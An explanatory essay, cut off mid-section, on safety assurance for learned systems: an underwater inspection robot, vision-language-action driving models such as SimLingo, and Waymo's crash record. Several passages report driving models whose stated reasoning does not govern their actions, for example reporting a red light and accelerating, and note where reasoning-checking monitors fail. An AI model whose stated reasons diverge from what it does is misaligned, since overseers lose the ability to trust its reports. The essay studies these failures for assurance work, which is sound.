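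The main example is an underwater robot with eight thrusters that inspects pipelines, power cables and similar equipment without a pilot. On each mission it follows waypoints, recognises the objects it has to inspect, keeps a safe distance from them and returns to a docking cage. It finds and classifies objects with YOLOv3, which is also the detector in Adelard's traffic-light claim. The missions took place in a simulated wave tank with six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage.

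### From hazards to a target for the classifier

"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so Dong and colleagues replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its safety requirements. They then need a separate claim to justify why these requirements are enough. For requirements stated as probabilities, this means choosing a tolerable risk for the whole vehicle. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues suggest similarly comparing the vehicle with the human divers and operators of remotely controlled robots who would otherwise do the inspections. They warn that historical data on diver and operator performance may be lacking, and they do not set a number for the tolerable risk.

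The next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through the design one connection at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "too late" and "wrong value" to whatever flows through it. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, consequences and mitigations. In the underwater vehicle, one connection runs from object detection to path planning. For the guide word "wrong value", the team identified misclassification as a cause and listed erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to equipment, a collision or a failed inspection as consequences. The mitigations were acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when in doubt, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. This minimum reliability is a component requirement, but it does not have a number yet.

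*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components. Analysts examine the system at three levels separately, then relate the levels, for example with a Bayesian network. Applying this analysis to underwater vehicles produced new guide words, as well as new causes and mitigations related to machine learning.

A HAZOP table shows what can go wrong but not how likely it is. Dong and colleagues therefore connect each cause to its consequences through a chain of intermediate events, and combine the chains into a fault tree. The event to avoid, such as coming too close to equipment, is at the top of the tree. Logic gates connect it to basic events at the bottom, such as a misclassification or a broken thruster. An OR gate needs only one of the events below it to happen, so the probabilities roughly add up if the events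 are rare. An AND gate needs all of them to happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. Engineers can calculate up the tree to find the risk for the vehicle, or down it to divide a tolerable risk among the basic events.

To illustrate the division with invented numbers, suppose the operator tolerates one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions. The engineers reserve half of this for faults in thrusters and navigation, which leaves vision a probability of 0.0005 per mission. A misclassification leads to a loss of safe distance only if the acoustic guidance also fails to keep the vehicle away, which happens 5% of the time. The classifier can therefore make a dangerous error in at most 0.0005/0.05, or 1%, of missions. If it classifies ten objects per mission, it can make at most about one dangerous error per 1,000 classifications.

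The 5% has to be the failure rate of the acoustic guidance in cases where the classifier is wrong. If cluttered surroundings cause errors in both, and the guidance fails in half of these cases, the limit on the classifier drops to one error in 10,000. An AND gate therefore needs its own evidence that the inputs fail independently, as does the vote between BMW's sensors.

Dong and colleagues drew part of such a fault tree for their vehicle. They had no number for the top event, so they could not derive one for the classifier. They also left undeveloped the claim that the fault tree analysis is sufficient.

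### An error rate weighted by use

The component requirement limits λ, the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. To estimate λ, Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into cells and calculate

λ = Op₁·λ₁ + Op₂·λ₂ + … + Opₘ·λₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that an input in use belongs to cell i. λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input from that cell.

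In an invented example with three cells, the same classifier works at two sites:

| Cell | Error rate | Share at site A | Contribution at A | Share at site B | Contribution at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.0002 | 70% | 0.00014 | 40% | 0.00008 |
| Cloudy water | 0.001 | 25% | 0.00025 | 40% | 0.0004 |
| Object half buried in sand | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.002 |
| All inputs | | 100% | 0.00089 | 100% | 0.00248 |

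If the fault tree allows one error in 1,000, the classifier is good enough for site A but makes about two and a half times the allowed number of errors at site B. Half-buried objects cause more than half of the errors at site A, although they make up only 5% of the inputs, so engineers who want to lower λ would start with them.

### Filling in the cells

The method uses much smaller cells than these. Dong and colleagues first demonstrated it on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The method has four steps.

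1. They choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. From the smallest distance between points of different classes, they derived a cell width of 0.004 for a square with sides of length 1. This gave 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. They estimate the profile with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every collected data point and adds up the bumps. The result is right only if the data have the same proportions as the inputs in use. Developers often balance training data on purpose so that a classifier learns rare classes too, and then they have to reweight the data or collect new data.
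3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If the cell contains labelled data, that label counts as correct. If it contains contradictory labels, they set its error rate to 1, which is cautious. If it contains no data, they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct.
4. They multiply each error rate by the cell's share of the profile and add the results.

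The third step measures a kind of robustness, the share of nearby inputs on which the classifier gives the same answer. Bloomfield and colleagues rejected pointwise robustness as support for a claim about a whole system. Dong and colleagues avoid part of this objection because they count an answer only if it is also correct. They note that a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust. They also weight each region by how often inputs fall in it, while other methods treat all regions alike.

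Camera images have far too many possible cells. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and splitting each value's range in two would already give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. For the underwater vehicle, the team therefore used a variational autoencoder, a variant of the network in SMIRK's monitor, to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimated the profile from the compressed images. They then randomly sampled reconstructed images, added small random changes to each and measured how often the classifier was wrong.

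### Two estimates that disagree

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the points in the square and to two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On the image datasets, they compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to mislead it.

| Data | Training | Error on test set | Estimated λ |
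|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | Normal | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | Normal | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Photographs | Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

They consider λ more informative than the test error because it also covers inputs close to the test data. Adversarial training makes the photograph classifier twice as bad by test error but three times as good by λ.

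However, λ is by definition the error rate on inputs from the operational profile. If the test data follow that profile, as the method assumes of the collected data, the ordinary test error estimates λ directly. For the digits, the two estimates differ by a factor of 50, so at least one of them is a poor estimate of the error rate in use.

The method itself could explain some of the gap. If a classifier is wrong everywhere in a cell without data, its wrong answers outvote the correct label and it gets an error rate of zero, which would make the estimate for the points too low. Reconstructed images lose detail, so reconstructed digits may be easier to classify than real ones. The random changes may make the photographs harder to classify, if they produce images that no camera would deliver. In a separate test on a medical decision tree, the method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random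 samples. This supports the sampling, but it doesn't show that the profile or the test images are realistic.

The team plotted λ for the underwater vehicle as curves without giving values. Adversarial training lowered λ, but it also lowered the detector's average precision on the simulated test images from 0.92 to 0.85. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections. The score for the docking cage fell most, from 0.91 to 0.71, so a robot that has to dock on its own may be worse off with the lower-λ detector.

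A fault tree needs a separate error rate for each dangerous kind of mistake. The method can provide these rates because engineers can count only the misclassifications that matter for a given hazard, but the vehicle study gives a single overall λ. On a wheeled robot that had to recognise five real traffic signs, adversarial training cut the average score from 0.99 to 0.80, and the team concluded that such training can also make a classifier less reliable.

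### Keeping the links up to date

If the robot with the invented error rates moved from site A to site B, the claim about its classifier would become false even if its software stayed the same. A design change can also make a claim out of date. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, propose a development method in which a computer rechecks the assurance case against the engineering models and, later, against data from the running system.

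The example in ACCESS is a different underwater vehicle, which does maintenance work in an enclosed pond. A safety controller sits between the operator and the autopilot. One claim is that when the vehicle comes close to a stationary obstacle, the controller switches to a cautious mode and reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s. An ordinary GSN diagram would cite a design document as evidence for this, but ACCESS uses a small program that searches the model of the controller for the transitions into the cautious mode. If an engineer deletes one of these transitions, the next evaluation marks the evidence as failed. Another claim is that the controller can't get stuck, which the software checks by rerunning a mathematical proof.

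The same approach works for spreadsheets. Wei and colleagues list the failure rates of the parts in a sensor's power supply. Their rule requires safety mechanisms or the design itself to make more than 90% of the total failure rate of the safety-related parts harmless. In the published figures, that total is 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and not covered, so the harmless share is 93.4%. If an engineer replaced the microcontroller with one whose error correction catches 90% of memory failures instead of 99%, the uncovered rate would rise to 17.5, the harmless share would fall to 86.4%, and the software would flag the claim.

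These checks find links that are out of date, but they can't show that a link was ever correct. The program that looks for the transitions doesn't test whether 0.1 m/s is slow enough to prevent a collision. Someone also has to write each check correctly. The published program is described as looking for transitions t4, t5 and t6, but its code looks for t4, t6 and t7.

Once the vehicle is running, the software re-evaluates the case every 50 milliseconds. Wei and colleagues tested this with simulated data. The only published runtime rule checks that obstacle readings are within a valid range, such as −50 to 50 for a relative distance, so a sensor that reports 40 instead of 4 would pass. Dong and colleagues suggest runtime updates that would detect the move to site B. The vehicle would re-estimate its operational profile from the images it receives, without needing labels, and an algorithm would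 check for sudden changes.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much time the method saves. An engineer with the full software needed 87 minutes for a power supply unit, another with general modelling tools needed 262, and a third with text documents needed 505, even without the two runtime steps. Each condition had only one engineer, so differences between the engineers may explain part of the result.

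### Confidence as a number

An automatic check either passes or fails, but reviewers also have to decide how strongly to believe the top claim. Many assurance cases combine measurements with expert judgement, which makes it hard to see how much risk remains. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, argue for calculating confidence with subjective logic, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Each claim gets a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u that add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

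b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

A recall of 98% has an uncertainty of 0.038 if it is measured on 50 images but only 0.002 if it is measured on 1,000. A single probability of 98% would not show this difference.

Their example is a classifier that must not miss signs for roadworks. They split the top claim into what happens when the assumptions about camera and weather hold and what happens when they don't. An extension of the law of total probability then combines the opinions:

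| Claim | Basis | b | d | u | Expected probability | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises the signs if the assumptions hold | 500 of 510 images | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| The assumptions hold | "Very likely", with high confidence | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| The car detects violated assumptions and switches it off | No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
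| It meets its safety requirements | Calculated | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The gap between 0.98 and 0.896 in the last row shows reviewers that the favourable estimate depends partly on missing knowledge. They can also see where to look for better evidence, starting with the safeguard in the third row.

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway found that proposed techniques of this kind can give implausible results. Herd and colleagues cite their study and accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. Their own example illustrates the problem, because the law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 0.94, for the top claim, while the published figure is 0.98. In subjective logic, the expected probability is b + a·u, where a is the base rate, the probability that one would assume without any evidence. The published figure implies a base rate of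 about 0.98, whereas a base rate of 0.5, the usual choice for a yes-or-no claim, also gives 0.94. The higher base rate, which doesn't appear in the table, reduces the calculated chance of failure from 6% to 2%.

The numbers also measure different things, since the first row is a success rate per image and the second is a degree of belief about the conditions. The requirement is that the classifier does not miss signs, but it missed ten in the test. The test therefore refutes the requirement as written, but the calculation uses the result as strong evidence for it.

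### Looking for defeaters first

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 starts with such objections. It adds them to CAE as explicit defeaters, and developers must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the roadworks sign example, they would have to find out why the classifier missed those ten signs. If all ten were dirty, they could collect more images of dirty signs or add a limit to the claim, and neither step needs a figure for overall confidence.

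Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to look for reasons the system might be unsafe instead of only confirming that it is safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. The argument should also be as deductive as possible, a softer version of Rushby's earlier proposal. Assurance 2.0 still allows probabilities to support a claim, for instance in a "calculation" step.

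It is hard to know when the search for defeaters is complete. Chen and colleagues object that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a claim, so developers can easily overlook a concern. They propose examining each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They also list confirmation bias, confidence measurement and the handling of remaining doubts as unsolved problems. So a team that has answered every defeater it found still has to judge how much the ones it missed might matter.

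In the underwater-vehicle study, Dong and colleagues estimate λ at 0.4891% for the points in the square, with an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. Their formula for the bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, but with the variance they list, 0.000004, it gives 0.88%. The published bound fits if the figures in the variance column are actually standard deviations.

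Even then, the bound is so tight only because the calculation treats the cells as independent. The bumps in the estimated profile are about 50 cells wide, so one data point affects thousands of cells. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify. For images, including those from the vehicle, the bound covers only the uncertainty from testing a sample of regions. The team assume that errors in the estimated profile and in each region's error rate are negligible, so the bound does not include them.

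More careful statistics could include these errors, but they would not help with the functions that λ leaves out. Chen and colleagues, who include Xingyu Zhao from the underwater team, object that the earlier work doesn't fully explore how its arguments about learned components fit into a case for the whole system. The vehicle's detector has to locate each object, report it in time and track it, and Dong and colleagues left the claims about all three undeveloped. If the detector correctly classifies a pipe but places it a metre too far away, the vehicle can still come too close.

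## A driving system made of one learned model

The detector in Dong and colleagues' vehicle is a separate part with its own output, so they could at least list the claims they left undeveloped. Some newer driving systems have no separate detector. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns camera images into a path for the car. A vision-language-action model is a network of this kind that also reads and writes text, so it can take instructions from a passenger and comment on its driving.

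*SimLingo* (2025) describes a driving system made of one learned model. Renz, Chen and colleagues developed it at Wayve, a British company that builds learned driving systems, and tested its driving only in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Another team has since drafted a safety case for the model.

### Where a requirement could go

In a conventional system, perception software finds road users, prediction software estimates where they will move, and planning software chooses a path. Engineers define what each part passes to the next, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds, and can write a requirement for each output.

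SimLingo takes in a front camera image, the car's speed and a route, given as GPS points or as a command such as "turn left". The network converts these inputs into long rows of numbers and processes them together. It first writes a comment on what the car should do and why, then outputs two sets of points. One set gives the car's planned position every quarter of a second, which sets the speed. The other gives a position every metre, which sets the path. Two simple controllers turn the points into acceleration and steering.

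SMIRK must find at least 93% of pedestrians, but engineers can't write that requirement for SimLingo because its network contains no explicit list of pedestrians. In Jackson's terms, a linking argument needs a specification S for some part of the machine, at an interface where engineers can define a correct output and test for it. The smallest part of SimLingo with such an interface runs from the camera image to the path, which is almost the whole system. Requiring that no path lead into a pedestrian practically restates the operational requirement. The linking argument is then very short, but the component requirement is about as hard to test as the operational one.

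SimLingo can also answer questions about a scene, so a tester could ask it about pedestrians and count the errors. But Renz and colleagues point out that such answers can be completely separate from the driving; a model may, for example, report a red light and accelerate anyway.

### The safety case for SimLingo

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on hazards that come from a passenger's instructions. For example, the car may hit somebody behind it if a passenger tells it to reverse. Most of the team work at York University in Canada, not at the University of York in England, which developed AMLAS.

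Their hazard analysis started from five functions of SimLingo and nine scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They asked how each function could fail and what the failure would lead to in each scenario. They rated each result by severity, likelihood and how well people could control it, and wrote safety goals for the most important hazards. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

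The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context specifies that SimLingo runs in CARLA with a camera as its sensor, and that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Two of the branches below it contain the claims that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. For each one, Yu and colleagues wrote a reusable GSN template that splits the claim by scenario. An analyst fills in the template with the details of a particular system, then searches that system's documents for evidence for each of the lowest goals.

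The main published evidence is the paper that introduced SimLingo. The table lists the paper's results beside the five functions. This comparison is not part of the safety case.

| Function in the hazard analysis | Published result |
|---|---|
| Processes camera information properly | Answers to questions about the scene score 58 out of 100 |
| Reaches the destination | Completes 67% of 220 short test routes without an infraction |
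| Comments on the driving situation | Comments score 79 out of 100 for similarity to reference comments |
| Aligns its actions with language | Follows 73% of test instructions |
| Rejects dangerous instructions | No rejection rate |

There is no result for the function at the centre of the safety case. The 73% comes from a test called Action Dreaming, in which SimLingo predicts a path for an instruction but the car doesn't drive it. Some of the instructions are dangerous, such as driving into a traffic cone, and following them counts as success. A switch in the text input determines whether SimLingo should follow every instruction (on) or reject unsafe ones (off). Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably means that this switch is off. This is one of the few places where engineers could write an ordinary component requirement, namely that the software around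 the model never turns the switch on.

Each function is defined only as something SimLingo "is able to" do, which a single success would satisfy. None includes a threshold, so the 67% success rate neither supports nor refutes the claim that SimLingo reaches its destination. The test routes are about 150 metres long and deliberately difficult, so 72 failures in roughly 33 kilometres don't give a crash rate for ordinary driving. A developer who claims that the car is sufficiently safe still has to specify an acceptable crash rate.

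The nine scenarios also include some that SimLingo can't handle. It has only front-view images, so it can't detect somebody behind the car and reject an instruction to reverse. Renz and colleagues describe no training instructions for reversing, and they report that SimLingo can't follow a U-turn command because its training data contained none. A reviewer can find these gaps without running any tests, by comparing the scenarios with the sensor list and the training data.

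Yu and colleagues present the work as a first step and leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, contradictions between inputs, and uncertainty for later templates. Hazards that don't involve an instruction also need more attention. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may report nonexistent objects and brake for them, or fail to detect pedestrians.

### Requirements on the training data

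A developer can specify the data used to train the network, since nobody can specify the inside of the network itself. SimLingo learned from 3.1 million samples of driving by a rule-based program that had access to the simulator's internal data, such as the positions of other vehicles. Requirements on the training data could state which situations the samples must include, how often, and how accurate the labels must be.

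If the data meet these requirements, the developer can conclude that the network had an opportunity to learn the behaviour, but not that it learned it. In one training scenario, the car must make room for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. SimLingo's front camera can't show that vehicle, so the model can at best react to indirect signs of it. The data would still pass a check that the scenario is present and correctly labelled.

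Labels can also be wrong in ways that matter for the safety case. Renz and colleagues decided whether an instruction was safe by calculating the car's new path and checking it for collisions with other road users, whose recorded movements they replayed unchanged. A lane change can therefore be labelled "safe" because a car in the next lane happened to keep its distance in the recording. But the safety case assumes that other road users behave randomly, so its definition of a dangerous instruction differs from the one SimLingo learned.

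The replay also covers only ten time steps, or 2.5 seconds at four samples a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in that time. If an instruction to speed up leads to a crash after three seconds, the collision check won't detect the crash. A data requirement could fix this by setting a minimum period for the check, derived from the car's stopping time.

### Behaviour in defined scenarios

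A developer can also set requirements on what the car does in particular situations, without setting any on the inside of the model. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 1,000 kilometres, and that the developer allows one collision of this kind per 10 million kilometres. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, 30,000 independent simulated encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit. The calculation resembles ISCaP's, but it combines the misperception rate and the crash rate into one number, so it needs no interface inside the model.

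SimLingo is far from such figures. On Bench2Drive, the set of 220 test routes, it succeeded in 88% of cases that tested emergency braking, 82% for traffic signs, 57% for overtaking, 54% for merging and 53% for giving way. Developers can see from these results where the system fails but not why. If the system had separate parts, engineers could check whether the detector had missed a vehicle or the planner had misjudged a gap.

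Retraining also takes more work to check than in ISCaP, where a new detector leaves most of the argument unchanged. Retraining a single driving model can change its behaviour in any scenario, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.

An assurance case needs separate evidence that results from a simulator hold on the road. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo in computer reconstructions of real road scenes. SimLingo avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 41 of 60 runs, most of which lasted only a few seconds. It had learned only from CARLA's images, so the different look of the reconstructed scenes may partly explain the failures.

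A car can also pass an instruction test by accident. For example, a car that always turns left at a certain junction passes a test that tells it to turn left. You et al. therefore ran each scene twice with opposite instructions, both of them safe and possible. In CARLA, SimLingo completed 30 of 384 requests (8%), and completed both requests in only 2 of 192 pairs. With looser criteria, it completed 49% of requests and 36% of pairs. These figures don't contradict the 73%, because the maps, the criteria and the way of giving instructions differ from those in Action Dreaming. But they suggest that SimLingo follows instructions much less reliably outside the test its developers designed.

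Six cases in the same benchmark are directly relevant to the rejection branch of the safety case. They include prohibited requests to park in an occupied space, follow another car too closely and cut in dangerously. SimLingo carried out none of the six requests, but its driving failed the safety criteria in all six cases. An analyst who counted every prohibited request that the car didn't carry out as a rejection would record six successes in the safety case.

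A model that ignored language would also get six out of six. To show that SimLingo rejects an instruction because it is dangerous, a tester must also show that it follows the same instruction in a scene where doing so is safe. The two branches of the safety case therefore need shared tests with matched scenes, but the templates develop the branches separately.

### Predicted paths

The points that SimLingo outputs are its clearest internal interface. Engineers can test separately whether the two controllers follow a given path closely enough, and the result remains valid when they retrain the network. Renz and colleagues tested the format of the points on SimLingo-BASE, a smaller version without language functions. Adding a second set of points, for the path, reduced the measured rate of collisions with static objects from 0.68 to zero.

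A requirement on the path itself is harder to write. In Action Dreaming, a lane change counts as successful if the path ends closer to the instructed end point than to the end point of the original path. If the original path stayed in its lane, a car that ended up just over the line between the two lanes would still count as successful. A useful limit would have to be derived from the widths of the car and the lane, as Gauerhof and colleagues derived their 50 metres from a stopping distance.

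Developers often test a planner on recorded drives by measuring how far its predicted path is from the one the human driver took. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes earlier findings that a planner can do well on such tests using only the car's own motion. Some planners hardly changed their paths when the images were badly corrupted, but changed them a lot when the recorded speed was altered. Motion alone can be enough because a car that has been driving straight at 50 km/h usually continues to do so. Exceptions, such as a child running into the road, are too rare to affect the average error much. A small average error therefore doesn't show that the planner uses the camera to avoid people.

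Recorded drives also can't show what happens after an error, because the error changes the next image, as it does with TaxiNet. Renz and colleagues note that there is no evidence that results on recorded data carry over to tests in which the model drives.

### Stated reasons

SimLingo's comments seem to provide the missing interface. If the comment determines the path, a developer can split the claim that the car stops into two component requirements. The first would be that the model mentions every pedestrian who is about to cross, and the second that the path fits the comment. Engineers could test both, and together they would support the claim.

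This argument fails if the comment doesn't affect the path. Renz and colleagues ran SimLingo with and without its comments and found no statistically significant difference in driving. It completed 67% of routes infraction-free with comments and 65% without them.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between reasoning and path directly in four other models. The researchers stopped each model after it had written its reasoning, changed the text and let the model continue to a path. For example, they replaced a statement that the car should stop for a pedestrian with one that the way was clear. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The remaining effect of the reversed reasoning was small compared with the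 effect of blanking the cameras.

A model's design can explain such a result. In ORION, one of the four, the planner receives a separate row of numbers from the language model, not the written text. The text and the path may agree because both depend on the same image, even though neither causes the other.

VLADriveBench, a study in CARLA cited by *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), also found that ORION's reasoning has no effect on its actions, but concluded that the reasoning of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 does shape that model's actions. Manalu and colleagues included Alpamayo 1.5 among their four models and found a weak connection. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect can be much smaller than that and still matter on the road. Either way, a developer would have to measure the connection for each model, and again after each retraining.

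Even when testers have measured a connection, their result covers only the changes they tried. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes an experiment on the earlier Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the image altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, but not the stated reason. A reviewer who read only the stated reasons would not have noticed that the car's actions had changed.

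Correct answers about causes don't guarantee a suitable path either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically related to the accuracy of the predicted paths.

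Several teams are trying to strengthen the connection in training. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons in the training data from the internal records of the rule-based planner that produced the motion, so that each one is the planner's actual reason. SimLingo's developers had already done something similar, generating its training comments from the object that the rule-based driver was reacting to. SimLingo's driving still hardly depends on those comments, so accurate reasons in the training data are not enough. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) instead adds a training reward for reasoning that matches the action, as judged by a second learned model. A safety case that relied on this method would also need evidence about the second model.

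### A separate monitor

A runtime monitor can check the model's output before the controllers act on it. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* compares the model's stated reasoning with the path while the car is driving. It can detect when the model says it will stop but then accelerates. But if the model misses a pedestrian, reports a clear road and accelerates, the reasoning matches the path and the monitor does not detect the error.

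To catch this error, a monitor needs its own information about the road, for example from a radar or LiDAR scanner. The developer can then write an ordinary component requirement for the monitor. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop. If the monitor reports every stationary obstacle in the car's path while it is still at least that far away, and can override the model, the car stops in time whatever path the model has chosen. The argument linking the operational requirement to the component requirement relies on the monitor, so the developer doesn't need to know how the model works.

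False alarms from the monitor are a hazard, and this approach covers only the hazards that the monitor checks for. A rule for obstacles ahead, for example, doesn't prevent the car from turning across oncoming traffic or entering a road the wrong way. Each further rule requires the monitor to perceive more, such as the speed of oncoming cars or the meaning of a sign, and a monitor with enough rules becomes a second driving system made of separate parts.

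As with BMW's sensors and the underwater robot's acoustic guidance, the developer also has to test the monitor in the situations where the model fails. Heavy rain, for example, may obscure the camera's view and weaken the LiDAR returns at the same time.

### Modules or whole behaviour

The argument for keeping modules is that engineers can specify, test and replace each one, and trace a failure to its source. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which proposes adaptive safety limits for driving, observes that none of the architectures it reviews for driving with vision-language models has a safety guarantee built into its structure. Some keep an interface where engineers could add one. In VLM-MPC, for example, the model sets only the desired speed, the following distance and some weights, and a conventional controller does the driving. Engineers could make the controller reject any following distance below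 a fixed minimum, and the safety case would then need no evidence about the model to support that limit.

However, an interface is only as good as the requirements engineers write for it. SMIRK rejected the construction worker because of a badly chosen requirement, and the limit on misses in the LiDAR example depended on an assumption that single-frame tests can't check. Tests of whole behaviour avoid the need to translate operational requirements into component requirements because they measure what the car does. Learned systems can also drive better. On CARLA's official leaderboard, SimLingo-BASE scored 6.9 points out of 100 with only a camera, while the previous best system scored 1.2 with a camera and LiDAR. Three submissions of the same SimLingo-BASE model scored 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3, so all of them beat the previous best, but all of these scores are very low.

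The argument for testing whole behaviour seems stronger for common situations, because a developer can collect enough encounters and needs no theory of which internal errors matter. For rare and severe events, this testing requires the hundreds of millions of miles that RAND calculated, which modules and monitors were meant to make unnecessary. Simulation can supply enough encounters, but only real driving can show whether they were the right ones to simulate, so a developer of a single-model system depends more than others on the record of a fleet in service.

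## Waymo's fleet record and its school-bus failures

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published crash data for about 271 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel. The data are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Yet in the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. These events don't count in the crash comparison because the cars didn't hit anyone.

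### How Waymo argues for safety

Waymo's safety case is based on the "avoidance of unreasonable risk", a principle that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adopts from standards such as ISO 26262. Waymo divides the work into three layers. The hardware layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and the behavioural layer covers how the software drives. The operations layer covers the people and procedures around the fleet, including remote staff. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads as support for the argument.

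Favarò and colleagues at Waymo developed this into a full safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They use acceptance criteria, which are conditions that a software release must meet before Waymo deploys it. Some criteria apply to overall performance, such as the predicted crash rate, while others apply to single events, so a release with a good average can still fail because of how it behaved in one situation.

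In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues turned the criteria into guidelines for approving a release. Reviewers estimate the new version's remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The guidelines also cover who makes that decision. They are meant to suit any developer's technology, so they contain no requirements for particular components.

After approving a release, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the metrics it based the approval on, so field testing is part of the argument. The fleet's crash record supports the top claim directly, without relying on claims about components, and a change in that record can show that an earlier judgement was wrong.

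### The crash comparison

The latest figures on Waymo's safety website run to the end of June 2026. They cover 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The website gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, and readers can work out the approximate counts from the two:

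| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |

The intervals in the last column come from a simple Poisson calculation on these counts, not from Waymo. They are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known. Even so, chance can't explain a difference of this size. Three months earlier, at 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

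All these figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Waymo compares them with human crash rates on surface streets (roads other than motorways) in the areas where it operates. Waymo's (2025) downloadable files also include a "dynamic benchmark", which weights human crash rates by where the robotaxis drive.

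The weighting can matter a lot. Suppose human drivers have 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 0.4 in the centre, and drive equally far in both. Their average is 0.25. If the robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.34, and a comparison with 0.25 would make them look worse than they are.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result doesn't apply to other roads. The distance driven is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths. However, their calculation assumes that nobody dies and that the system stays the same, whereas Waymo changes its software every few weeks or months.

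A single release has far fewer miles on record than the whole fleet. If the fleet uses a version for nine weeks at two million miles a week, that version drives 18 million miles and, at Waymo's average rate, would be expected to have 0.2 serious crashes. If the new version made serious crashes five times as frequent, the expected number would rise to one, and there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. Waymo therefore needs other evidence to approve each release. One release in 2025 had a fault that the crash data could not reveal.

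### Why the cars drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals and to stay stopped until the signals end. On a road without a divider, this applies to traffic in both directions. The signals are flashing red lights and usually a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side of the bus.

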